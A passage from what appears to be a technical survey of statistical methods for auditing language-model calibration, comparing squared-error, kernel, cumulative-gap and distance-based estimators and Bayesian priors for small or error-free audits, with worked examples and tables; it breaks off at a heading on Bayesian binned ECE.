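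*The Verification Tax* is a single-author preprint, and it misquotes the title of one of the two studies whose results it extends. Its finding that the required sample grows as 1/d³ for binned ECE is sound, and Ciosek and colleagues support it. All its results so far are for passive sampling, where the auditor takes questions as they come. Wang finds that fewer questions are needed when the auditor can choose them by the model's confidence.

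### A confidence interval for the squared error

An auditor can avoid the 1/d³ growth by reporting the squared calibration error, or its root. Sun and colleagues provide an estimator and a confidence interval for it. For each answer, let u be the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong) minus the stated confidence. The estimator multiplies the u values of every pair of answers in the same bin:

$$T = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{b=1}^{B}\frac{1}{n_b-1}\sum_{i\neq j \,\in\, b} u_i\,u_j$$

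The noise in two different answers is independent, so the average product equals the square of the bin's average gap and needs no correction for noise. If all the answers in a bin have the same stated confidence, the result is identical to the debiased squared error.

Suppose a bin contains four answers marked 95%. A right answer has a u of 0.05 and a wrong one has −0.95. If one answer is wrong, the three pairs of right answers contribute 0.0025 each and the three mixed pairs −0.0475 each, for an average of −0.0225. If two are wrong, the pair of errors contributes 0.9025, and the average rises to +0.119. At high confidences, the evidence of overconfidence comes almost entirely from pairs of errors in the same bin. If the sample contains few errors, dividing it among many bins leaves few such pairs.

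The standard deviation of T shrinks in proportion to √B/n for a calibrated model but only in proportion to 1/√n for a miscalibrated one, so an interval built for one case is wrong for the other. The rates differ because the measured gaps are squared. Noise that moves a gap from zero to one point changes its square by 0.0001, while noise that moves it from ten points to eleven changes its square by 0.0021.

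Sun and colleagues start with the usual normal interval for a miscalibrated model and adjust it to exclude negative values. They then include zero in the interval if T is below a threshold that a calibrated model would rarely exceed. Taking square roots converts the result to percentage points.

Small errors are harder than large ones to estimate to within a given number of percentage points. One image classifier had a root squared error of 7.5%, with a 90% interval from 6.7% to 8.3%. After a standard correction to its confidences, the estimate on the same test images was 1.05%, with a wider interval, from 0 to 2.3%. The required sample grows as 1/d^2.5 for errors close to zero, the same rate as for detection, but only as 1/d² for larger errors.

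Estimating the squared error takes fewer examples, but squaring gives large gaps more weight. If 5% of answers have a gap of 20 points and the rest have none, the true calibration error is one point but the root squared error is 4.5 points. An auditor who reports the root squared error should not describe it as the average gap.

### Why the bootstrap fails

In simulated audits of 100 predictions each, Sun and colleagues found that the bootstrap's coverage was too low when the calibration error was small. Repeated answers explain much of the problem. The bootstrap samples from the audit's answers with replacement, so the same answer often appears twice in a sample. When the pairwise estimator pairs an answer with its own copy, the product of their u values is always positive. On average, this adds back the noise that the estimator was designed to remove, so the bootstrap results centre on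 a value that is too high.

The effect appears in a model that predicts Alzheimer's disease. Its estimated root squared error was 4.5%. The bootstrap interval of 3.0% to 11.3% suggests that the model is miscalibrated, but the interval of Sun and colleagues ran from 0 to 8.3%. Two other resampling methods had adequate coverage in the simulations, but their intervals were much wider.

In the paper's tests with different numbers of bins, the new interval's coverage fell below the target in one case, which had only ten bins and confidences concentrated near the top of the scale. Gaps in opposite directions can cancel within a wide bin, and when they do, T estimates something smaller than the true squared error. In theory, the number of bins must be well above the fourth root of n and well below n, which for 10,000 answers means well above 10 and well below 10,000.

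### The test on 100 business-ethics questions

Sun and colleagues applied this interval to four language models on 100 business-ethics questions from MMLU. Only Llama-2-7b-chat, with a binned ECE of 37.3%, was significantly miscalibrated. The other three had binned ECEs from 7.2% (Qwen-3-14B) to 13.9% (Llama-3-8B-Instruct).

A 90% interval for the root squared error excludes zero only if the estimate reaches a threshold. That threshold depends on the number of answers, the width of the bins and the range that confidences could cover, which for four options is 25% to 100%. With bins five points wide, the threshold is 11.8 points for 100 answers, and it would be 3.7 points for 1,000 answers and 1.2 points for 10,000.

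The threshold is so high partly because it allows for noise in every bin, although verbal confidences fall in only a few. In the extreme case, a model gives 90% confidence for all 100 answers. If it were calibrated, it would make ten errors on average. A direct binomial test with a 5% false-alarm rate detects overconfidence at 16 errors. The interval excludes zero only at 23 errors, which a calibrated model would reach in about one in 10,000 audits. For 80% power, the true gap between confidence and accuracy must be about nine percentage points with the binomial test and about 16 with the interval.

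The binned ECEs are also inconclusive. Much of the 7.2% for Qwen-3-14B could be noise, because a calibrated model that gave 20 answers at each of five confidence values around 90% would have an expected binned ECE of about five percentage points. Testing the mean gap between confidence and accuracy, or the one or two confidence values that each model stated most often, would have made better use of the same 100 answers.

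## Do kernel and other bin-free estimators need fewer examples?

Binning separates two nearly equal confidences if a bin edge falls between them, and pools quite different ones if none does. Some estimators avoid bins by smoothing the data. This removes the arbitrary edges, but the estimates are about as noisy as those from bins of comparable width. Other bin-free measures do need fewer graded answers, because they measure something easier to estimate than the true calibration error.

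### Smoothing the outcomes

Kernel-density ECE estimates the accuracy at a stated confidence t from all the graded answers, giving more weight to those with confidences near t:

$$\hat a(t) = \frac{\sum_i K(t,p_i)\,y_i}{\sum_i K(t,p_i)}$$

As before, pᵢ is an answer's stated confidence, and yᵢ is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The kernel K sets the weights. With a Gaussian (bell-shaped) kernel, an answer one bandwidth away from t has 61% of the weight of an answer at t, and an answer three bandwidths away has about 1%. The bandwidth plays the role of bin width.

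The estimator then averages the absolute difference between the estimated accuracy and the confidence. *Mix-n-Match* (2020) takes this average over a smoothed distribution of confidences. *A Consistent and Differentiable Lp Canonical Calibration Error Estimator* (Popordanoska, Sayer and Blaschko, 2022) averages over the graded answers themselves, leaving each answer out of its own estimate. It also replaces the Gaussian with a beta kernel, which stays between 0 and 100% and narrows near both ends. At a bandwidth of 0.01, the kernel's standard deviation is 4.9 percentage points for an answer given with 50% confidence and 1.4 points for one given with 99%.

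Popordanoska and colleagues set the bandwidth by trying several values and keeping the one that best predicts each confidence from the others. This works for token probabilities. With verbal confidences, ties make the method favour the smallest bandwidth tried if every stated value occurs at least twice. The estimator then treats each stated value almost separately, which is sensible but makes the kernel unnecessary.

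Popordanoska and colleagues give a convergence rate of 1/√n, at which halving the margin of error would take only four times as many answers. This rate follows from treating the estimator as a ratio of averages, which is valid only while the bandwidth stays fixed. With a fixed bandwidth, the estimate approaches the error of a smoothed curve. It approaches the true calibration error only if the bandwidth shrinks as the sample grows. This slows the convergence, so the 1/√n rate does not contradict the slower rates for estimating the true error.

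### Smoothing the gaps

Błasiok and Nakkiran (2023), in *Smooth ECE*, smooth the differences between outcome and confidence instead of the outcomes:

$$\text{smooth ECE}_\sigma = \int_0^1 \Big|\,\frac{1}{n}\sum_i K_\sigma(t,p_i)\,(y_i-p_i)\Big|\,dt$$

This expression never rises as the bandwidth σ increases, because a wider kernel lets more gaps in opposite directions cancel. The measured error therefore equals the bandwidth at exactly one value, which binary search can find. Błasiok and Nakkiran define smooth ECE as that value, so the auditor doesn't have to choose a bandwidth. For example, a smooth ECE of two points is computed with a bandwidth of two points.

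They argue that smoothing would be necessary even with unlimited data, because the true calibration error can jump when confidences barely change. Suppose a model gives every answer 97% confidence and is right on 97% of them, so its calibration error is zero. A second model is equally accurate but gives its right answers 97.01% confidence and its wrong ones 96.99%. No user would notice the difference, but the second model's true calibration error is 5.8 points, while its smooth ECE is only about 0.2 points.

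The names of these measures are easy to confuse. Błasiok and Nakkiran's smooth ECE, which some papers call "convolved ECE", differs from the smooth ECE that Lane lists, which smooths the outcomes with a fixed bandwidth of 0.01. Lane also lists a separate "smooth calibration error". In a language-model audit with 200 questions, ffrench-Constant and colleagues report Błasiok and Nakkiran's measure alongside ten-bin ECE.

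### An example at 95% and 99%

Suppose a model states 95% confidence in half its answers and gets 96% of them right. It states 99% confidence in the other half and gets 98% of them right. Its true calibration error is one percentage point, but its mean calibration gap is zero because the two errors cancel. The table shows the value each estimator would give with unlimited data.

| Estimator | Bandwidth 0.01 | Bandwidth 0.05 |
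|---|---|---|
| Smooth ECE formula | 0.95 points | 0.20 points |
| Kernel-density ECE, Gaussian kernel | 1.0 | 1.8 |
| Kernel-density ECE, beta kernel | 1.2 | 1.7 |

With a bandwidth of 0.01, the two stated values are four bandwidths apart and hardly affect each other. The wider bandwidth mixes them. Smoothing the gaps then makes the calibration error look too small, because the underconfidence at 95% cancels most of the overconfidence at 99%. Smoothing the outcomes makes it look too large, because both estimated accuracies move toward the overall 97%. With the Gaussian kernel they become 96.8% and 97.2%, so both groups seem to have gaps of 1.8 points.

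Błasiok and Nakkiran give a more extreme example for the version of kernel-density ECE that averages over a smoothed distribution. For a calibrated model that always states 50%, this estimate is about 0.79 times the bandwidth, no matter how many answers the auditor grades. At a bandwidth of 0.05, that is about four percentage points. With unlimited data, smoothing the gaps gives zero for any calibrated model, including this one.

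In the example, smooth ECE's automatic rule sets the bandwidth to 0.0096 and gives an estimate of 0.96 points, close to the truth. But smooth ECE doesn't need fewer examples here than giving each confidence value its own bin. With 1,000 answers, the average estimate from either method would be about 1.1 points for this model and 0.6 for a calibrated one.

Another problem arises at the top of the scale, where a Gaussian kernel centred on 99% extends beyond 100%. With a bandwidth of 0.01, 16% of its weight falls outside the scale, and with 0.05, 42% does. If the estimator simply discards that weight, the answers with the highest confidences count too little. Błasiok and Nakkiran instead reflect it back, so weight that would have landed at 101% is added at 99%. This preserves the total, but a wide kernel still mixes answers whose expected error rates are far apart.

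Smoothing on the log-odds scale would help with that. *How Flawed Is ECE?* (2024) develops a version of ECE that does this, and Błasiok and Nakkiran extend their theory to it. In log odds, 95% and 99% are as far apart as 50% and 84%, so a kernel of moderate width keeps 95% and 99% separate. The drawback, as with Cox's slope, is that a stated confidence of 100% has infinite log odds.

### How much noise does smoothing leave?

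A Gaussian kernel of bandwidth σ reduces noise about as much as a bin of width 3.5σ. The factor is 2√π, which comes from comparing the variances of the two kinds of average.

We can use this to estimate the smooth ECE that a calibrated model would get by chance. For 1,000 answers with confidences spread evenly from 0 to 100%, it is about 3.0 points, compared with 3.1 for binned ECE with ten equal-width bins. If the confidences are spread evenly from 90% to 100%, it is about 0.9 points, compared with 1.6 for ten one-point bins. Most of that advantage comes from averaging over a wider range of confidences, and three or four bins would do about as well.

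The automatic bandwidth also makes the noise in smooth ECE fall more slowly as the sample grows, because the bandwidth shrinks along with the noise and a narrower bandwidth averages out less of it. For a calibrated model with continuous confidences, halving the measured smooth ECE takes eight times as many answers, compared with four times for binned ECE with a fixed number of bins. Błasiok and Nakkiran's guarantee scales the same way, since a sample on the order of 1/(sε²) is enough to estimate a smooth ECE larger than s to within ε. Halving ε therefore quadruples the sample for a badly calibrated model, where s is large and stays fixed, but multiplies it by eight for a nearly calibrated model, where s has to shrink along with ε.

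Their software gives bootstrap intervals, which deserve the usual caution when the error is small.

### Multiplying pairs of answers

The kernel calibration error uses a kernel in another way. Let uᵢ = yᵢ − pᵢ. The squared version, which *Combining Ensembles and Data Augmentation can Harm your Calibration* (2020) attributes to Widmann and colleagues, has the estimate

$$\frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i\neq j} u_i\,u_j\,K(p_i,p_j)$$

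The kernel estimator multiplies the u values of each pair of answers and gives the product more weight if the two confidences are close. It works on the same principle as Sun and colleagues' estimator but uses a kernel instead of bins, so its estimate also averages zero for a calibrated model.

An auditor can turn the estimate into a test by simulating outcomes in which each answer is right with exactly its stated probability, recalculating the estimate, and repeating this 1,000 times. If the real result is larger than 95% of the simulated ones, the auditor reports miscalibration. This works for every measure in this section, including those that noise inflates, because noise inflates the simulated results equally.

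The choice of kernel still matters. *A Unifying Theory of Distance from Calibration* (2022) recommends the Laplace kernel, whose weights fall exponentially with the distance between two confidences. The paper proves that a measure using this kernel stays within fixed bounds of a model's distance from perfect calibration, and that the Gaussian kernel gives no such guarantee.

Unlike ECE, kernel calibration error isn't an average gap. In the example with 95% and 99%, every answer belongs to a group with a one-point gap, but the square root of the kernel calibration error is 0.70 points with a Laplace kernel of bandwidth 0.01 and 0.52 points with a bandwidth of 0.05. Spreading the same gaps over more confidence values would reduce it further, because fewer pairs would have similar confidences. The measure suits tests and comparisons made with one fixed kernel, but a reader can't interpret the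 number alone.

### Adding up the gaps in order

Arrieta-Ibarra, Gujral and colleagues (2022), in *Metrics of Calibration for Probabilistic Predictions*, use neither bins nor a bandwidth. They sort the answers by stated confidence and keep a running total of the differences between outcome and confidence:

$$C_k = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{k}(y_i-p_i)$$

In a plot of C_k against k/n, the slope over any stretch of answers is the average calibration gap there. A calibrated model gives a roughly flat line, and overconfidence makes the line fall. One summary measure is the line's largest distance from zero. Another is the line's range, the highest point minus the lowest, which equals the largest total gap over any unbroken stretch of confidences.

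In the example, the line rises to 0.5 points over the answers marked 95% and returns to zero over those marked 99%. Both measures equal 0.5 points, half the true calibration error, because they measure one run of gaps in the same direction rather than the sum of all runs. A curve that crossed the diagonal many times would give a much smaller result.

In a finite sample, these measures are above zero even for a calibrated model, as binned ECE is. Arrieta-Ibarra and colleagues say the measures have no bias like that of binned ECE, but this is true only in the limit of unlimited data. For a calibrated model, the expected range is 1.6 times the standard error of the mean gap. Binned ECE with four equal-count bins has exactly the same expected value when the confidences are all similar. For 1,000 answers with confidences near 95%, this value is 1.1 points.

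The paper also says that binned measures need an "infinitely higher" density of observations. This conclusion assumes that bins keep getting narrower while the number of answers in each stays bounded, so it doesn't apply to an auditor who lets that number grow. The paper's binned measures also weight each bin by its width instead of its number of answers, which exaggerates the noise from nearly empty bins.

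The range does offer a test with a simple cut-off, about 2.5 standard errors of the mean gap for a 5% risk of a false alarm. To detect a uniform gap with 80% power, this test needs at most about 1.8 times as many answers as a test of the mean gap. If a model is overconfident by two percentage points at both 99% and 90% confidence, it needs up to about 1,400 answers instead of 770. But the range can detect many gaps that the mean gap misses because they cancel out.

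It isn't the best test for the example, though. The answers marked 95% produce 83% of the noise, and the true range of 0.5 points doesn't reach the cut-off until the sample has about 7,200 answers. Testing only the answers marked 99%, which are half the sample, gives 80% power with about 1,800 answers in total.

The method assumes that all confidences are distinct, so ties need special handling. Arrieta-Ibarra and colleagues break ties at random, which makes the line fluctuate within a large group of answers marked 95%. For verbal confidences, the auditor can instead record the total only at the end of each group. This cannot increase the range, so the usual cut-off remains safe.

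The plot is most useful for showing where a model is miscalibrated. Arrieta-Ibarra and colleagues applied it to an image classifier's predictions on its 1.28 million training images. It showed that the predictions with at least 97% confidence, a third of the total, were well calibrated, which was hard to see in the binned diagrams. For single categories of 1,300 images, binned ECE varied greatly with the number of bins.

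### Distance to calibration

Instead of asking how large the gaps are, an auditor can ask how far the confidences would have to move to make the model perfectly calibrated. Hu, Jambulapati and colleagues (2024), in *Testing Calibration in Nearly-Linear Time*, use the following definition:

$$\text{distance} = \min E\,|q-p|$$

The minimum is over all perfectly calibrated replacement confidences q. A replacement may depend on both the original confidence and whether the answer was right. This is acceptable because the minimum is used to measure how close the data are to some calibrated pattern, not to correct the model.

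Suppose the model in the example gives 500 answers at each value, with 480 right in the 95% group and 490 right in the 99% group. Moving five wrong answers from 99% to 95%, and five right answers from 95% to 99%, leaves 475 right in the 95% group and 495 right in the 99% group, so both groups are perfectly calibrated. This moves ten of the 1,000 answers by four points each, so the distance is at most 0.04 points. The true calibration error before the move is one point, 25 times that bound.

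This shortcut doesn't work when all the gaps have the same direction. The distance is never smaller than the absolute mean gap, so a model that is uniformly overconfident by two points has a distance of two points.

Hu and colleagues prove that distinguishing a calibrated model from one at distance d or more takes a sample on the order of 1/d². Their test calculates the smooth calibration error, which is proportional to the distance up to a constant factor:

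$$\max_w \Big|\frac{1}{n}\sum_i w(p_i)\,(y_i-p_i)\Big|$$

The maximum is over all weight functions w that stay between −1 and 1 and change by at most one point per point of confidence. Such a function can't change sign quickly enough to detect gaps that alternate between neighbouring confidences. In the example, w can differ by only 0.04 between 95% and 99%, and the maximum is 0.02 points.

For two other measures, smooth ECE and a variant of binned ECE with randomly placed bins, Hu and colleagues prove that detection needs at least on the order of 1/d^2.5 examples, apart from a logarithmic factor in one case. The proof uses models whose confidences take many values between a third and two thirds. The gap between confidence and accuracy is the same size at each value, but its direction is random. Moving confidences slightly between neighbouring values removes almost all of this miscalibration,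 so a test of distance from calibration may ignore it, but a test based on ECE has to detect it. Lee and colleagues proved the same growth rate for detecting an error anywhere on a smooth curve.

At d = 1 point, 1/d² is 10,000 and 1/d^2.5 is 100,000, with all constants set to 1. This is a tenfold saving, but a model can pass a distance test with gaps that would fail it on ECE. In the example, answers marked 99% contain twice as many errors as they should, and a test for a distance of one point would rightly pass the model. That is a serious limitation for an audit of high stated confidences. The theorems also require only a two-in-three chance of a correct verdict, so an audit with the usual error rates would need a larger sample.

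### Comparisons at the same sample size

Hu and colleagues tested three measures on synthetic data. Confidences were spread evenly from 0 to 99%, and accuracy was one percentage point above confidence at every level, so the correct value of each measure was one point. They ran 100 audits at each sample size and recorded the lowest of five thresholds, ranging from 1 to 10 points, that the model passed in most of the audits.

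| Graded answers | Distance | Smooth calibration error | Smooth ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65 | 3 points | 7 points | 10 points |
| 129 | 1 | 5 | 10 |
| 257 | 1 | 3 | 7 |
| 513 | no result | 3 | 7 |
| 1,025 | no result | 1 | 5 |
| 2,049 | no result | 1 | 3 |

Smooth ECE is clearly the noisiest of the three, as expected for a measure that also responds to local gaps. But the figures for distance are too favorable to be correct. With 129 answers, the mean gap has a standard error of 3.6 points and would exceed one point in about four audits out of five. The distance can't be smaller than the mean gap, so the model can't have passed a one-point threshold in most audits. Hu and colleagues mention that their software gave unstable results for this measure in larger samples, and the same problem may occur in smaller ones.

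A low threshold in this table doesn't mean the measure detected the one-point error. A test of the mean gap would need about 10,400 answers to detect that error, five times the largest sample.

Popordanoska and colleagues compared kernel-density ECE with binned ECE on synthetic data with four and eight answer options. The kernel estimate approached the true value as the sample grew, while the binned estimate was still poor with 20,000 examples. They checked the probabilities of all the options together, which requires binning in several dimensions and leaves most bins nearly empty. An audit of the confidence in the chosen answer has only one dimension, so we can infer little from this result about how many examples smoothing would save there.

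When the differences between models are large, the choice of estimator may not matter. *Combining Ensembles and Data Augmentation can Harm your Calibration* ranked several versions of an image classifier by ordinary ECE, and the rankings by debiased ECE and squared kernel calibration error were consistent with that ranking.

### Borrowed errors

Smoothing estimates accuracy at each confidence level using answers with nearby confidences, which is valuable for token probabilities. If accuracy changes gradually with confidence, answers marked 98.7% and 99.2% are good evidence about accuracy at 99%. Smoothing also prevents a tiny change in one answer's confidence from moving the answer into another bin and changing the result.

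But a kernel can't supply errors that the audit didn't observe. Suppose 100 answers marked 99% are all correct, and five of 100 answers marked 95% are wrong. With a Gaussian kernel and a bandwidth of 0.01, the estimated error rate for answers marked 99% is practically zero. With a bandwidth of 0.05, it is 2.1%, which looks like overconfidence. That estimate comes entirely from the five errors at 95%, where the model is perfectly calibrated.

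Neither estimate can show whether the true error rate at 99% confidence is 0.5%, 1% or 2%. The auditor should therefore report the bandwidth and the number of errors that occurred near the confidence in question. If there were none, the smoothed curve at that point depends more on the choice of kernel than on the model's accuracy.

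## What does a Bayesian estimate add when few or no errors have been seen?

A Bayesian estimate starts from an explicit assumption about the error rate and updates it with the graded answers. The result is a probability distribution over possible error rates, so an auditor who has seen no errors can still say how likely the error rate is to be below 1%. But the fewer errors the audit finds, the more this probability depends on the starting assumption.

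### The beta-binomial model

Statisticians call the starting assumption the prior. For the error rate e at one stated confidence, the usual choice is a beta distribution, whose density is proportional to

$$e^{a-1}(1-e)^{b-1}$$

The auditor chooses a and b. The mean of the distribution is a/(a+b), and Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, interpret it as the information in a + b earlier answers, a of them wrong. The probability of k errors in n graded answers is proportional to e^k(1−e)^(n−k). Multiplying the two gives another beta distribution, the posterior:

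$$\text{Beta}(a,\,b) \;\rightarrow\; \text{Beta}(a+k,\; b+n-k)$$

A 95% credible interval is a range that contains 95% of the posterior probability. With a = 1 and no errors, the posterior probability that the error rate exceeds x is (1−x)^(b+n). Setting this to 0.05 and solving for x gives a 95% upper bound. The exact bound behind the rule of three uses the same formula with b = 0.

The table compares three priors. The uniform prior, Beta(1, 1), treats all error rates as equally likely. Jeffreys' prior, Beta(0.5, 0.5), is another common default and puts more weight near 0% and 100%. Beta(1, 99) has a mean of 1%, the error rate that a stated confidence of 99% implies.

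| Prior | Upper bound, 0 errors in 100 | Probability that the error rate is below 1%, 0 in 100 | Upper bound, 0 in 1,000 | Upper bound, 10 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 2.9% | 64% | 0.30% | 1.69% |
| Jeffreys | 1.9% | 84% | 0.19% | 1.63% |
| Beta(1, 99) | 1.5% | 86% | 0.27% | 1.54% |

With 100 answers, the highest bound is almost twice the lowest. With 1,000, the bounds from the uniform prior and Beta(1, 99) nearly agree, because the real answers outnumber the 99 in the prior. The bound from Jeffreys' prior stays at about two thirds of the uniform one however many error-free answers the auditor adds, because when k is zero the first parameter of the posterior is still a, which is 0.5 for Jeffreys' prior and 1 for the uniform. With ten errors, these two bounds differ by about 4%.

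*The BUGS Book*, a guide to Bayesian software, warns that if the choice among vague priors affects the result, the data alone are probably too few to support a robust conclusion. By that standard, an error-free batch of any size is too small to estimate the error rate, but it can still be large enough to judge whether the rate is below a given limit. With 1,000 error-free answers, all three priors give estimates well below 1%.

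The posterior also gives the probability of errors in future answers. After 100 answers without an error, the chance that the next 100 contain none is 50% under the uniform prior and 71% under the Jeffreys prior.

### Which prior can an auditor defend?

Winkler and colleagues argue that no default prior is neutral when there are no events. Their example is a new X-ray contrast agent that caused no serious reactions in 167 patients. With a Beta(a, a) prior, the upper bound on the risk is 1.8% for a = 1 and approaches zero as a does. They also find the defaults unrealistic, since each puts half its probability on a risk above 50%. Tuyl, Gerlach and Mengersen (2009), in *The Rule of Three, its Variants and Extensions*, prefer the uniform prior (a = 1) to the other defaults.

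Winkler and colleagues prefer a prior based on what is already known. The older agent caused reactions in 0.15% of patients, so they set the prior mean to that value and assume a 95% chance that the new agent's risk is below 0.75%. The beta distribution that fits both numbers is Beta(0.042, 27.96), and the upper bound after 167 patients falls to 0.11%. The bound is this low mainly because the prior also implies even odds that the risk is below one in 500 million. Few doctors would agree with that, even though both inputs sound reasonable. An auditor should therefore check what a prior implies over its whole range, especially if the beta distribution's first parameter is far below 1.

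Their case against reporting only an upper bound is stronger. A screening test for a rare disorder had given about 13,000 correct negative results when one author's newborn daughter became the first to test positive. The probability that she had the disorder was under 2% if the test's false-positive rate was set to the rule-of-three bound, and 5% if it was set to the posterior mean. The bound was a cautiously high estimate of the false-positive rate, so it made her positive result look less worrying. Similarly, a company that wants to know the expected cost of a model's errors needs the posterior mean, which for no errors in 100 answers is 1.0% under the uniform prior and 0.5% under the other two.

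A prior is harder to agree on when the model's developer gains from a good result. Using Beta(1, 99) has the same effect as starting from the uniform prior and adding 98 right answers that nobody graded, though it may look like a modest concession to the developer's claim. To support an error rate below 1% when it finds no errors, an audit needs 298 answers under the uniform prior, one fewer than the exact method requires, but only 200 under Beta(1, 99).

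The uniform prior is the easiest to defend for the main verdict because it gives the developer almost no credit in advance. *Don't Pass@k* (2025), which proposes a Bayesian framework for evaluating language models, allows the prior to include earlier evidence when justified. In an audit, this evidence could be graded answers from an independent test of the same model on similar questions. Results from other models are weaker evidence and can count against the developer's claim, as GPT-5.2's overconfidence at 95% does. In any case, the auditor should set the prior before grading starts.

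If the parties still disagree, they can ask which prior would change the verdict. *Analysis of all-zero binomial outcomes with borderline and equilibrium priors* (2009) proposes asking an expert only whether certain "borderline" priors are plausible, instead of asking for a complete prior. Suppose an audit finds no errors in 100 answers and the limit is 1%. Among priors with a = 1, the upper bound falls below the limit only if b is at least 198. A prior with b = 198 already gives an 86% probability that the error rate is below 1%, so the audit would satisfy only someone who was at least that sure beforehand.

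### Do credible intervals contain the true error rate?

The main frequentist objection is that a 95% credible interval need not contain the true value in 95% of repeated audits. *Bayes is calibrated by construction*, a page in the manual for the statistics package Stan, explains that the interval has this coverage if the true values are themselves random draws from the prior. But a real model has a single error rate, which was not drawn from the auditor's prior.

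In simulations by Bowyer and colleagues, Bayesian intervals had excellent coverage with as few as three questions. However, the main simulations drew the true accuracies from the same uniform distribution that the intervals used as their prior, which guarantees the right average coverage. When they tested a mismatched prior, with true accuracies clustered around 83%, the Bayesian intervals were too wide in small samples, though this problem shrank quickly with more data. In the simulations with a fixed true accuracy, the highest value tested was 95%. For a true accuracy of 99% and 100 answers, a direct calculation gives the 95% Bayesian interval a coverage of 92%, the same as the Wilson interval's and far better than the normal interval's 63%.

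An informative prior can do much worse. The next table gives the exact coverage of the 95% upper bound for 100 graded answers.

| True error rate | Uniform | Jeffreys | Beta(1, 99) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 2% | 100% | 87% | 87% |
| 3% | 95% | 95% | 81% |
| 5% | 96% | 96% | 56% |

If the model makes five times as many errors as it should, the bound from Beta(1, 99) is too low in 44% of audits. This prior is based on the developer's claim, so it fails most often when the claim is badly wrong, which is what an audit is meant to detect. Jeffreys' prior is also risky for a pass-or-fail test. With it, 191 error-free answers are enough to accept that the error rate is below 1%, but a model with an error rate of exactly 1% would produce 191 error-free answers 15% of the time.

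Bayesians reply that auditors can calculate or simulate the coverage for any prior, as in this table, and report results for several priors. This answers the objection for a single error rate, provided the simulated error rates include bad ones. But the exact interval already guarantees its coverage for a single error rate, and it needs only one more answer than the uniform prior. Bayesian methods are more useful for quantities that have no simple exact interval.

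### Small evaluations of language models

Bowyer and colleagues point out that a Bayesian comparison of two models gives the probability that one is better than the other, which a confidence interval can't. For example, if one model makes no errors in 100 answers and another makes two on a different set of 100 questions, there is an 88% probability under uniform priors that the first has the lower error rate. When both models answer the same questions, Bowyer and colleagues recommend a statistical model that also estimates the correlation between their results.

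Other recent work applies the method to repeated attempts at the same task. *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior* (2025) gives each prompt its own beta posterior and then combines them, for example to estimate how many prompts produce a behaviour with more than a given probability. In its tests, a single run per prompt overstated reliability, while the posterior was usable after a few runs. *Don't Pass@k* replaces the beta prior with a Dirichlet prior, so the method also works for answers with more than two possible grades. On competition mathematics problems, this produced stable rankings with fewer attempts than the usual measures. The paper recommends declaring a difference only when two credible intervals don't overlap. This is stricter than testing the difference directly. If both estimates are equally precise, the difference has to be about 1.4 times as large.

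Repeated attempts at the same problems reduce uncertainty only about those problems. Ten attempts at each of 30 problems are not equivalent to one attempt at each of 300 different problems for predicting accuracy on new ones.

### Sharing information between stated confidences

So far, each stated confidence has had its own posterior. *Binary Classifier Calibration* (2014) extends this approach to a whole reliability curve. It puts a uniform prior on each bin and uses a Bayesian score to choose among all possible ways of setting the bin boundaries. It treats the bins as independent, so errors in one bin provide no information about accuracy in another.

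A model that links the stated confidences can produce tighter bounds. Suppose again that 100 answers marked 99% contain no errors and 100 marked 95% contain five. With a separate uniform prior on the error rate at each confidence, the upper bound on the error rate at 99% is 2.9%. If we instead assume that the true error rate is the same multiple of the rate implied by the stated confidence in both groups, and put a flat prior on that multiple, the bound falls to about 1.7% without any extra labels. Most of the improvement comes from the five errors at 95%, so the tighter bound is reliable only if the assumption of a common multiple holds.

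Ji, Smyth and Steyvers (2020), in *Can I Trust My Fairness Metric?*, use a more flexible curve. For a stated probability s, the corrected probability f(s) satisfies

$$\ln\frac{f(s)}{1-f(s)} = c + a\ln s - b\ln(1-s)$$

When a = b, this is Cox's straight line with slope a and intercept c. In this hierarchical model, each group of people in the data has its own a, b and c, but all the groups' values come from a shared distribution, which is also estimated. A group's estimates depend mostly on its own data when it has many labels, and more on the other groups' data when it has few. In a language-model audit, the groups could be subjects or languages. A small group with unusually bad calibration may end up looking too much like the rest.

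Ji, Smyth and Steyvers mention Gaussian processes as a way to avoid choosing one formula for the curve. A Gaussian process is a prior over whole curves. The auditor specifies how strongly the curve's heights at two stated confidences are correlated, usually with a correlation that falls as the confidences get further apart. Each graded answer informs the estimate of the curve nearby, and the credible band widens where answers are scarce. The distance over which the correlation fades acts like a kernel's bandwidth and carries the same risk of using errors at 95% confidence to judge answers at 99%.

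### A few labels and many unlabelled cases

Ji, Smyth and Steyvers developed their model to estimate differences in accuracy between demographic groups when labels are scarce. In one simulated example, estimating a five-point difference in detection rates to within one point took 96,000 labelled cases. To reduce the number of labels needed, they fit the correction curve to the labelled cases, apply it to the scores of all the unlabelled cases, and average the resulting probabilities together with the labelled outcomes.

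They tested this on six datasets, including credit and reoffending data, with four types of classifier. For each number of labels, they drew 100 random sets of labelled cases and treated the result on the full test set as the truth. The table shows the average error, in percentage points, for one of the four types, a small neural network.

| Quantity estimated | Labels | Observed frequencies | Beta-binomial | With unlabelled cases |
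|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy difference by race, Adult | 10 | 16.5 | 18.5 | 3.9 |
| Accuracy difference by age, Bank | 10 | 15.9 | 13.9 | 2.5 |
| Accuracy difference by race, Ricci | 10 | 23.5 | 17.7 | 14.6 |
| Detection-rate difference by gender, Adult | 200 | 16.3 | 14.3 | 4.3 |
| Detection-rate difference by gender, German | 200 | 0.7 | 1.0 | 1.6 |

The beta-binomial model alone helped little and sometimes did worse than the observed frequencies. Nearly all the improvement came from the unlabelled cases and the curve. The gain was small for Ricci, whose test set has only 40 cases. In the last row, the method did worst of the three.

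These gains don't carry over to a calibration audit. Ten labels can barely determine a curve with three parameters per group, so the estimate relies heavily on the prior, and the prior for the curve is centred on perfect calibration. That assumption is useful for estimating accuracy, but it is the claim a calibration audit is meant to test. Unlabelled answers show how often a model states each confidence, which helps to weight the gaps between confidence and accuracy, but they contain no information about the gaps.

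The method also became overconfident as the number of labels grew. Its credible intervals contained the true value too rarely, while those of the beta-binomial model remained accurate. Ji, Smyth and Steyvers attribute this to the shape of the curve. More labels reduce the uncertainty about a, b and c without correcting the formula's poor fit.

### Bayesian binned ECE

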